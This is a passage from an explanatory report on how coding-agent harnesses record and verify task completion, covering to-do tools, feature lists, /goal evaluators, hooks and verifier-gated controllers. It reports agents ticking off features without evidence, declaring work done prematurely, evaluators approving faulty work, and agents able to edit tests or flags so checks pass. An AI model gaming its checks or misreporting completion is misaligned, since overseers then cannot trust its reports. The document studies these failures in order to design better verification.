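None of these measures helps if the test misstates what the user wants, as a test for "accepted" does. The clerk could correct that test by answering one question about an example, and there is some evidence that such questions work. *Intent Formalization* describes a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and found the work less demanding. But the tasks were code-generation benchmarks, where a few examples can settle most of what the user meant.

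## Task lists, checklists and goal stacks in agent harnesses

An acceptance test can check whether the money for order 4417 has arrived, but a refund takes several steps, and the agent also has to track which ones remain. Classical programs used a goal stack for this. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, tests the goal at the top of its stack against its model of the world. If the goal is true, STRIPS pops it off the stack. Otherwise it picks an action that would make the goal true and pushes it onto the stack, with the action's preconditions on top.

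Suppose the goal is that the customer has a letter confirming the refund. Writing the letter requires a refund, so "refunded" goes onto the stack. A refund requires approval, so "approved" goes on top of it. STRIPS applies the action "ask finance" to its model, tests "approved" again, and pops it because it is now true. It can then apply the refund action, and then the action that writes the letter.

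When a goal has two parts, STRIPS tests the whole goal again after handling each part. Suppose the shop wants the order refunded and a balance of at least 100, with 150 in the account and 80 owed. The balance condition passes its test, so STRIPS pops it from the stack. The payment then makes "refunded" true but leaves only 70 in the account. STRIPS has kept the joint goal on the stack beneath its two parts, and the final test of that goal fails because the payment has undone the balance condition.

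Soar, a general architecture for problem solving from the 1980s, creates a subgoal when it reaches an impasse, for instance when it can't choose between two actions. It removes the subgoal, and any subgoals below it, once the impasse is resolved. PRS also stacked subgoals within each intention, but it removed a subgoal when the plan for it finished. A stack ensures that control returns to the parent goal, but the rule for removing subgoals determines whether the system first checks that the subgoal was achieved.

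### To-do tools

Coding agents often keep a to-do list, which they edit through tool calls. In Claude Code's older tool, TodoWrite, each item has text, a status and a label for the progress display. According to Anthropic's migration notes, the newer Task tools add fields such as an owner, free-form metadata and links to items that block one another. None of these fields is a condition that the harness evaluates. Claude creates an item as "pending", sets it to "in_progress" when it starts the work, and to "completed" when it judges that the work has succeeded.

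The planning tool in OpenAI's Codex is similar. In the code of AGCodex, a fork of Codex, a plan item consists of a step and a status, both plain strings. Codex's instructions for GPT-5.1, in the commit *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)*, require exactly one item to be in progress at a time and forbid completing items in batches. They also allow the model to "simply mark all the planned steps as completed" if it has done everything in one pass. The refund agent could therefore mark "Refund order 4417" as completed once the bank accepts the payment, and the tool would have no basis for rejecting the update.

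Both companies now rely less on these tools. Anthropic provides them by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. It recommends turning them on only for applications that log or display the agent's progress. In *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, Vaughan (2026) describes a similar change in Codex but would keep the tool for interactive sessions, where developers can follow the plan on screen and the plan survives compaction.

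In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI advises developers to remove prompts that ask the model to announce a plan or report its status, because these can make it stop abruptly before the work is finished. One likely reason is that a status report sent without a tool call ends the turn.

### Plan files

A longer task may need a file that remains available after the conversation ends. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes design documents that the agent revises as it works. OpenAI reports that a very similar file enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

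Users posted the template in a forum thread, *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*. Its "Progress" section has checkboxes for small steps and must record every stopping point. A separate section about the plan's purpose explains what the user will gain and how the user can see it working. The plan must be complete enough for an agent with no memory of earlier sessions, or a human novice, to carry out the work from the file alone.

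A plan file can also contain checks. OpenAI's guide to modernising old code uses four files that describe the code to be changed, the intended new system, and how to check that existing behaviour still works. But the checkbox for a step and the instructions for checking it may be in different files, so a ticked box doesn't show that the agent ran the check.

### The feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) puts the check for each task in its list item. Anthropic had seen two problems with agents that build web applications over many sessions. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. Later in a project, an agent would see that much of the application existed and declare the job done.

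In Anthropic's design, the first session therefore only prepares the work. An "initializer" agent writes a start-up script, a progress log and a list of features that expands on the user's short request. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had over 200 entries. The entry for the new chat button has a category, a description, five steps and the flag `"passes": false`, because every feature is initially marked as failing. The steps are to open the main page, click the button, and verify that a new conversation exists, that the welcome screen appears and that the sidebar shows the conversation.

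Two members of Anthropic's staff, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe the routine for later sessions:

1. Read the progress log.
2. Start the application and run a brief test of its basic functions.
3. Choose one feature whose tests do not yet pass.
4. Build it and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
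6. If features remain, start another session with an empty context.

"All flags are true" is a goal condition that ordinary code can evaluate, and it prevents the agent from finishing just because the application looks far along. But the code reads a file that the agent wrote. If the agent sets a flag without following the steps, the condition is still met, as it would be in a BDI agent whose transfer plan only adds the belief `refunded`. Anthropic chose JSON for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. Prabaker and Wilson's talk makes clear that the format can't prevent such edits.

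### Keeping the goal in view, dividing it and testing it

A list can help an agent remember its goal. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as their context grows, so repeating the goal near the end of the context should help. TodoWrite does this as a side effect, because each call rewrites the whole list. The newer tools change one item per call, and the model has to request the full list to see it again.

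Decomposition, the division of a goal into smaller ones, addresses a different problem from verification. An agent that works on one feature per session is less likely to leave several half-built. OpenAI's *Prompting* gives developers separate advice on splitting up a task and on letting Codex verify its work. Smaller tasks are easier to test, as *Prompting* observes, but somebody still has to write and run the tests.

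The refund could appear in a list in any of these forms:

| Entry for order 4417 | What changes its status |
|---|---|
| "Refund the order" | The agent writes "completed" |
| "The customer has the refund", with the step "Check that the bank credited 80" | The agent follows the step and writes "true" |
| "The customer has the refund", linked to `test_refund_arrived` | Code compares the bank's record with 80 and writes the result |

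All three entries remind the agent of the refund. The second also specifies what evidence to look for, and a clerk who doubts the result can repeat the step. Only the third gets its status from a test. In an older prompting guide, Anthropic recommended a similar approach, in which the agent writes a file of tests before it starts, each with a status such as "passing", "failing" or "not started". Here too, the reliability of the status depends on whether the test program or the model updates it.

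### Experiments with lists and checks removed

*Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) separates recording from checking most clearly. Its agent, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, worked through 241 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The harness stored the agent's observations and progress and showed them to the model. It also checked each action before carrying it out, and blocked actions that were invalid, had repeatedly done nothing, or skipped a step the task required first.

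The researchers removed one component at a time and counted the tasks that contained the error which that component was meant to prevent.

| Component removed | Tasks with the error, full harness | Tasks with the error, component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored observations and progress | 14 | 48 |
| Checks before an action | 0 | 30 |

Without the checks, the model could still see its recorded progress but made the error in 12 percent of the tasks. Sixteen tasks ended in a fatal mistake that the full harness had avoided, and in 12 of these the score fell to −100 at the action that counted as the error. The two rows define an error differently, so comparing them doesn't show which component is more important. Each reduced harness also ran only once. The checks tested whether an action was allowed, not whether the agent had reached its goal.

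*AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces published computer models of cells, then removes parts of them to find out what each contributes. The agent succeeded in 88.9 percent of tasks when one component planned the work and another carried it out. When a single agent did both, success fell to 65.4 percent and the average cost rose from $6.30 to $9.80. The single agent also had to fit everything into one context, so the worse results can't be attributed to the lack of a separate planner alone.

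Anthropic's later experiments used checklists to grade the work. The task was to build a program for making retro video games. A planner expanded a one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work called sprints. Before each sprint, the building agent and a separate evaluator agreed on a written contract that defined "done". The contract for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. Anthropic reports that when the work failed a criterion, the failure was specific enough for the builder to fix without further investigation.

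The same model working alone produced a game maker that looked plausible, but the game did not respond to input. In the version built with contracts, the player could move. Building it cost over 20 times as much and also involved a planner and an evaluator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checklist. It is also a single example, judged by one Anthropic employee.

Anthropic removed the sprints when Claude Opus 4.6 came out because the model could work coherently for longer without them. Anthropic kept the planner because without it the builder started straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The models seem to have needed less decomposition as they improved, although Anthropic published no success rates for the versions with and without sprints.

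### How lists fail

An agent can tick off an item without evidence, or with the wrong evidence. In *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post, Fode reports that agents often marked features as complete after testing small units of code, even though the features failed in the user interface.

Automatic checks can have a similar gap. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes an agent whose changes were merged into the main version of his software before any checks had passed. The merge rules relied on registered checks to block a change, but none had been registered yet. The checks started after the merge and sometimes failed. A condition such as "no check has failed" is true before any check has run. The feature list avoids this problem because every flag starts as false.

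A completed list also doesn't show whether a requirement is missing from it. Meiklejohn's agent had written 154 tests, and none of them covered the central function of his site. The refund agent could complete a list with entries for the approval, the payment and the letter while the customer is still owed the postage. A long list doesn't solve this, because the initializer that writes 200 entries works from the same short request as the builder and may misread it in the same way.

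Some requirements appear on the list only in a form the agent can check. Prabaker and Wilson describe a music program that an evaluator tested by setting the tempo, writing a melody and adding drums. The controls worked, but the evaluator could not hear the music, which listeners found poor.

A list can also become out of date. Prabaker and Wilson report that an early list of hundreds of features forced later sessions to follow mistaken design decisions. Anthropic's later planner therefore described what the user should be able to do and left most technical details open.

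*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) measured the effect of a fixed plan on GAIA2, a benchmark whose simulated world changes while the agents work. One agent delegates tasks to others and can revise those tasks along the way. The success rate fell by 10.2 points when this agent could not revise the tasks, and by 6.3 to 7.8 points when it could not update the other agents' context, tools or budget.

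An agent that is allowed to revise its task list can also delete an item it can't complete. Claude Code's tools let Claude remove any item it considers unnecessary, whereas Anthropic's older guide tells the model that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". The two rules can coexist if the agent is free to change its steps but needs the user's permission to change what counts as done. When finance moves to a new system, for example, the refund agent should be able to replace the step "email finance" on its own, but not delete the condition "the bank credited 80".

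The clerk's ban on writing to the customer before finance approves does not fit naturally on any of these lists. Items move from pending to completed, but the agent has to observe the ban from the start until finance approves. If the agent marks the ban "completed" on Monday because it has not written to anyone, the ban will look as if it no longer applies. If the agent leaves it "in progress", it cannot also mark the refund "in progress", because Codex allows only one active item. Jadex avoided this problem by giving maintenance goals their own life cycle, with no final state.

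The Task tools partly solve this, because the agent can record that "write to the customer" is blocked by "get approval from finance". But the agent still decides when the approval counts as complete. The link also applies only to items on the list, not to the mail tool, so it would not cover an unplanned reply to a customer who asks where the money is.

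## Completion conditions judged by a separate evaluator

An agent working from a task list ticks off its own items. In spring 2026 the coding agents Codex and Claude Code each gained a command, `/goal`, that stores a completion condition and sends the agent back to work until the condition holds. OpenAI added the command to Codex in April. The programmer Simon Willison called it OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", a technique in which a script keeps restarting a coding agent on the same task. Codex uses the same model to do the work and judge the condition, while Claude Code uses a second model as the judge.

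### One turn in Claude Code

The user types `/goal` followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters. For order 4417, the clerk might write:

```
/goal The bank's record, printed in full, shows a credit of 80 for
order 4417, and no message went to the customer before finance
approved. Or stop after 20 turns.
```

This text is also the agent's first instruction, so work begins at once. Suppose the agent asks finance, gets the approval and calls the payment service, which replies "accepted". The agent then reports that it has refunded the order. Without a goal, the turn would end and control would return to the clerk. With a goal, as Anthropic explains in its documentation, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason:

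- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the agent takes the reason as guidance.
- "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" clears the goal and records it as failed.

The evaluator should return "not yet met" here because the conversation contains no bank record. If it includes that reason, the agent can query the bank in its next turn and print the answer.

The evaluator cannot query the bank, run commands or read files, so it can judge only what the agent has shown in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to state how Claude should prove the result, for example by running a specific test command. The limit of 20 turns also depends on the conversation, because Claude reports its progress towards the limit and the evaluator reads that report.

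A bank transfer may take days, and repeated verdicts of "not yet met" could lead the agent to pay again, like the classical agent that reran its payment plan. Claude Code reduces this risk by skipping the evaluation if a background command, such as a script that waits for the bank's report, is still running when a turn ends. It also returns control to the user and keeps the goal if the agent goes several turns in a row without using a tool.

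None of Claude Code's three verdicts means "the evidence is missing", so missing evidence has to count as "not yet met". This is safe if the reason given with the verdict specifies what the agent has to show. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding sessions with simulated users, has a separate verdict for missing evidence, "unresolved", alongside "satisfied" and "unmet".

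### A script at the end of the turn

Anthropic built `/goal` on *hooks*, checks that Claude Code runs at fixed points in a session. A Stop hook runs whenever Claude finishes responding. It can put a question to a model, as `/goal` does, but it can also run an ordinary script. If the file `test_refund.py` contains the two acceptance tests for order 4417, this script is enough:

```bash
if pytest test_refund.py >&2; then
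    exit 0
fi
exit 2
```

The agent can stop if the exit code is 0, but if the code is 2 it must keep working and receives the output of the failed test as the reason. The tests query the bank directly, so the agent's report of the refund doesn't affect the result, however confident it is.

Small mistakes in such a script can disable the check. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a script that ends with any other exit code and prints no valid instructions normally lets the agent stop. Pytest, the program that runs the tests, returns 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only runs pytest would let the agent finish with a failed test.

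A Stop hook is also crude. It applies to every session that its settings file covers, so if a user asked about a different order, the hook would still send the agent back to order 4417. Claude Code overrides the hook after it blocks eight times in a row with no tool call in between, although users can raise this limit. The script can only allow or refuse a stop. It has to allow one if the refund has arrived or has become impossible, so the shop needs a separate record of which happened.

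Anthropic also offers an experimental hook that starts a second agent, which can read files and run commands before it gives its verdict. This agent can find evidence that the first agent never showed, but its verdict is still a model's judgement.

### Goals in Codex

Codex stores a goal with the conversation thread, together with its status and the tokens used so far. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists four states. Two bloggers who read the source code in June 2026, 60ke, in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, and Shi, in *Codex Source Dive (II)*, found six:

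| State | What it means | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Codex may start further turns | The user |
| Paused | Codex waits for the user | The user or the harness |
| Complete | The objective is achieved | The acting model |
| Blocked | The agent cannot remove an obstacle | The acting model |
| Budget-limited | The goal's token budget is used up | The harness |
| Usage-limited | A general usage limit applies | The harness |

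After a turn, Codex starts another only if the goal is active and within budget, nothing else is running and no user message is waiting. It then gives the model the objective again, with instructions for an audit. The model has to assume that the goal is not complete, derive concrete requirements from the objective and check them against the current state of the work. In the instructions that 60ke reproduces, the audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work." Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, adds that passing tests are not enough if the objective includes more than they cover.

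The acting model carries out this audit itself, then calls a tool named `update_goal`, which accepts only "complete" or "blocked". The call contains only that status, so the harness has no evidence to check. OpenAI's guide says that a model's belief that it is probably done is not enough, but another OpenAI page tells users that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition". The audit may make that confidence better founded, but the guide contains no measurements of its effect.

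The instructions also allow the model to report "blocked" only after the same obstacle has persisted for three consecutive turns. This should discourage an agent from giving up at the first error. But if the customer has closed the account, the bank's first reply is enough to show that the agent is blocked, and the agent wastes the next two turns.

One clear advantage of prose over a true-or-false test is that it can define partial success. OpenAI gives the example of reproducing *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper that comes without its random seeds or trained networks, which made an exact reproduction impossible. But the goal required a report that separates reproduced results from approximate and blocked ones, so Codex could still finish the task without overstating what it had done.

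### Success, failure and continued pursuit

Claude Code's three verdicts correspond to the parts of Goal(s, P, f). "Met" means the success condition s is true, and "impossible" means the failure condition f is true. "Not yet met" means neither is true, so the agent continues even though its plan has ended. Clearing a goal by hand works like a drop condition in Jadex, since the goal ends without having failed. Codex's budget-limited state means the agent has stopped but the goal is neither achieved nor impossible, which is another case the basic agent loop tends not to distinguish.

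The correspondence is only partial. In a classical agent, s and f are formulas, and checking them against the same belief store always gives the same result. The condition in `/goal` is prose, and a model could judge the same conversation differently on two occasions. The user also doesn't have to write an f, so the evaluator has to infer that a closed account rules out the refund. This makes the verdict less predictable, but the evaluator may also recognise an obstacle that no programmer would have listed.

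The timing also differs. A classical interpreter checks s and f before every step of a plan. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a Stop hook runs once per turn, and a turn may include hundreds of tool calls.

A check at the end of a turn is early enough for some constraints. In OpenAI's standard example, Codex has to bring a program's response time below 120 milliseconds while all correctness tests keep passing. If an edit breaks a test, the check finds the failure and the agent can repair the code. An end-of-turn check is too late for the clerk's ban, because the customer may already have the letter by then.

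An early letter also makes the clerk's condition permanently false, because it requires both paying the refund and obeying the ban. The correct verdict would be "impossible", and Claude Code would clear the goal even if the agent had not yet paid the refund. A lenient evaluator might return "met" once the refund arrives, which would hide the violation.

The clerk would do better to leave only the refund in the condition and enforce the ban with a *PreToolUse hook*. Like the action filters described earlier, this hook runs before a tool call and can cancel it. The block applies in every permission mode, including the one that skips Claude Code's permission prompts.

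### A gate that refuses to let the agent stop

Suppose the condition is reliable and the agent cannot stop until it holds. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, measured how much this achieves on tasks that require a certain number of results. Each task has an environment, an objective, a verifier V, a target number N and a budget of steps. V(x) is 1 if the item x is valid and 0 if not. With Dₜ as the set of different items that the agent has submitted or attempted by step t, the verified progress is

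valid_countₜ = |{x ∈ Dₜ : V(x) = 1}|

and the run is complete if and only if this number is at least N. For a shop with 100 refunds to make, x would be an order and V a query to the bank. An order that the agent submits twice counts once.

Cai and colleagues compared three controllers, the programs that carry out or reject the agent's actions. The standard controller lets the agent stop whenever it chooses. The *verifier-gated* controller does not let the run end while the count is below N, even if the agent claims to have finished or tries to hand a question to the user. The state-tracking controller has the same gate and keeps a record of the work. In searches for items, this controller removes duplicates and moves a repeated search on to the next unseen page. In a backlog of small jobs, it directs the agent to those still open.

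Thirty-six search tasks required finding 10 to 100 items in software repositories, and 24 backlogs required completing 3 to 20 small jobs, such as repairing a file's metadata. Each model ran in two agent frameworks. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the target, with both frameworks combined.

| Model | Search, standard | Search, gated | Search, state-tracking | Jobs, state-tracking |
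|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 6 | 72 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 36 | 72 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24 | 35 | 74 | 25 |

On the small jobs, neither the standard nor the gated controller completed a backlog with any model. The gate prevents an agent from stopping early but does not help it find the remaining work. In the gated search tasks, 87 to 88 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's submissions were duplicates.

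The state-tracking controller does part of the agent's work, so results obtained with it reflect both the model and the controller. A stronger model can sometimes succeed with a more general record. GPT-5.4 reached the target in 72 percent of the search tasks with either of two ordinary memory systems and no gate, while GPT-4.1 mini reached it in at most 6 percent with the same systems.

Commercial harnesses also had trouble when tasks required many items. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 solved many search tasks that required 50 items, but in each condition they solved only three of nine that required 100. Adding a checklist to the prompt did not help. These runs tested the products' usual loops, and newer models may be more persistent.

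This kind of gate has a success condition but no failure condition. That does little harm in the benchmark, where Cai and colleagues chose tasks that agents should be able to complete. In the shop, one closed account among the 100 customers would keep the count at 99. The agent could not hand the problem to the clerk and would work until its budget ran out.

*openJiuwen* (2026), which describes a coding harness from Huawei, includes a way out. After each round of work, its Goal Mode returns "continue", "complete" or "blocked". The harness separately checks limits on attempts, time and resources. With Φₜ as the verdict after round t, and gₜ = 1 if the run has reached a limit, the task stops at round

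T = inf{t : Φₜ ≠ continue or gₜ = 1},

the first round in which either of these happens. The log can then distinguish success, an obstacle and an exhausted budget.

In Goal Mode, the verdict on completion can come from the acting agent's own report, a separate evaluation of the run, or both. Huawei's team reports results only for the whole harness, so the experiment does not compare these options or isolate the effect of Goal Mode. With Claude Fable 5, the harness solved 84.0 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of command-line tasks, while Claude Code solved 83.8 percent with the same model, a difference well within the margin of error.

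### Criteria agreed before the work

In Anthropic's game-maker experiment, the builder drafted the contract for each round of work, and the evaluator reviewed it until the two agreed. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would and examined its database, rather than relying on the builder's report. Each criterion had a minimum score, and the whole round failed if any score fell below its minimum.

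Anthropic had separated the evaluator from the builder because agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. The evaluator, which also ran on Claude, was too lenient at first. It found real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, an engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its instructions. Anthropic found this much easier than making the builder critical of its own work, but the evaluator still missed faults in features it had not explored thoroughly.

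By using the program, the evaluator found faults that a written report could easily hide. In a music application built later with Claude Opus 4.6, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in the next round that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. By then the evaluator checked the work only after the builder had finished, and Anthropic concluded that the evaluator was worth its cost only for tasks that the model could not do reliably alone. This conclusion rests on one engineer's experience with a few applications, not on measured success rates.

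The user also has no part in the agreement between builder and evaluator. Both models may misread the request in the same way, so the clerk should read the criteria before the work begins.

### What each design can detect in the refund

The three basic designs differ mainly in the evidence the judge receives. In this table, the condition is that the bank has credited 80 for order 4417 and that no message reached the customer before finance's approval.

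| What went wrong | The acting agent judges | A second model reads the transcript | Code queries the bank and mail records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never called the payment service but claims a refund | Detectable if it reviews its own calls | Detectable, since no tool result supports the claim | Detectable |
| The service accepted the payment, but no money arrived | Detectable if it queries the bank | It can see that proof is missing, but not where the money is | Detectable |
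| The bank reversed the payment after the agent's last query | Detectable if it queries again | Not detectable | Detectable if the code runs after the reversal |
| The payment service sent an early receipt | Detectable if it checks that service | Detectable only if a tool result mentions the receipt | Detectable if the code reads that service's log |
| The clerk also wanted the postage refunded | Perhaps, from the clerk's messages | Perhaps, from the clerk's messages | Not detectable without a test for it |

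The acting agent has the tools to detect almost everything here, but if it misreads "refunded", it will check its own work using the same misreading. In Codex's audit, the agent is instructed to look for proof, but it still decides what counts as proof.

A second model has not planned or carried out the refund, so it may be quicker to notice that the bank's record is missing and can then send the agent to get it. But it depends on the agent to show the record in full, and a confident report may mislead it, as such reports misled the judges in Advani's experiments. After compaction, some of the evidence may also be missing from the conversation.

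An evaluator written in code does not depend on the agent's report, but if its test leaves out the postage, it will miss the postage every time. A model that reads the clerk's earlier messages might notice the mistake, unless it looks only at the condition.

Claude Code users can set "all tests in `test_refund.py` pass" as the condition of a `/goal`. The agent runs the tests, code determines the result, and the evaluator model only has to read it. The agent could change the tests first, so the condition should also forbid editing the file. The evaluator can enforce this only if the edit is visible in the conversation. A Stop hook runs the tests itself, but it also needs the test file to be protected from edits.
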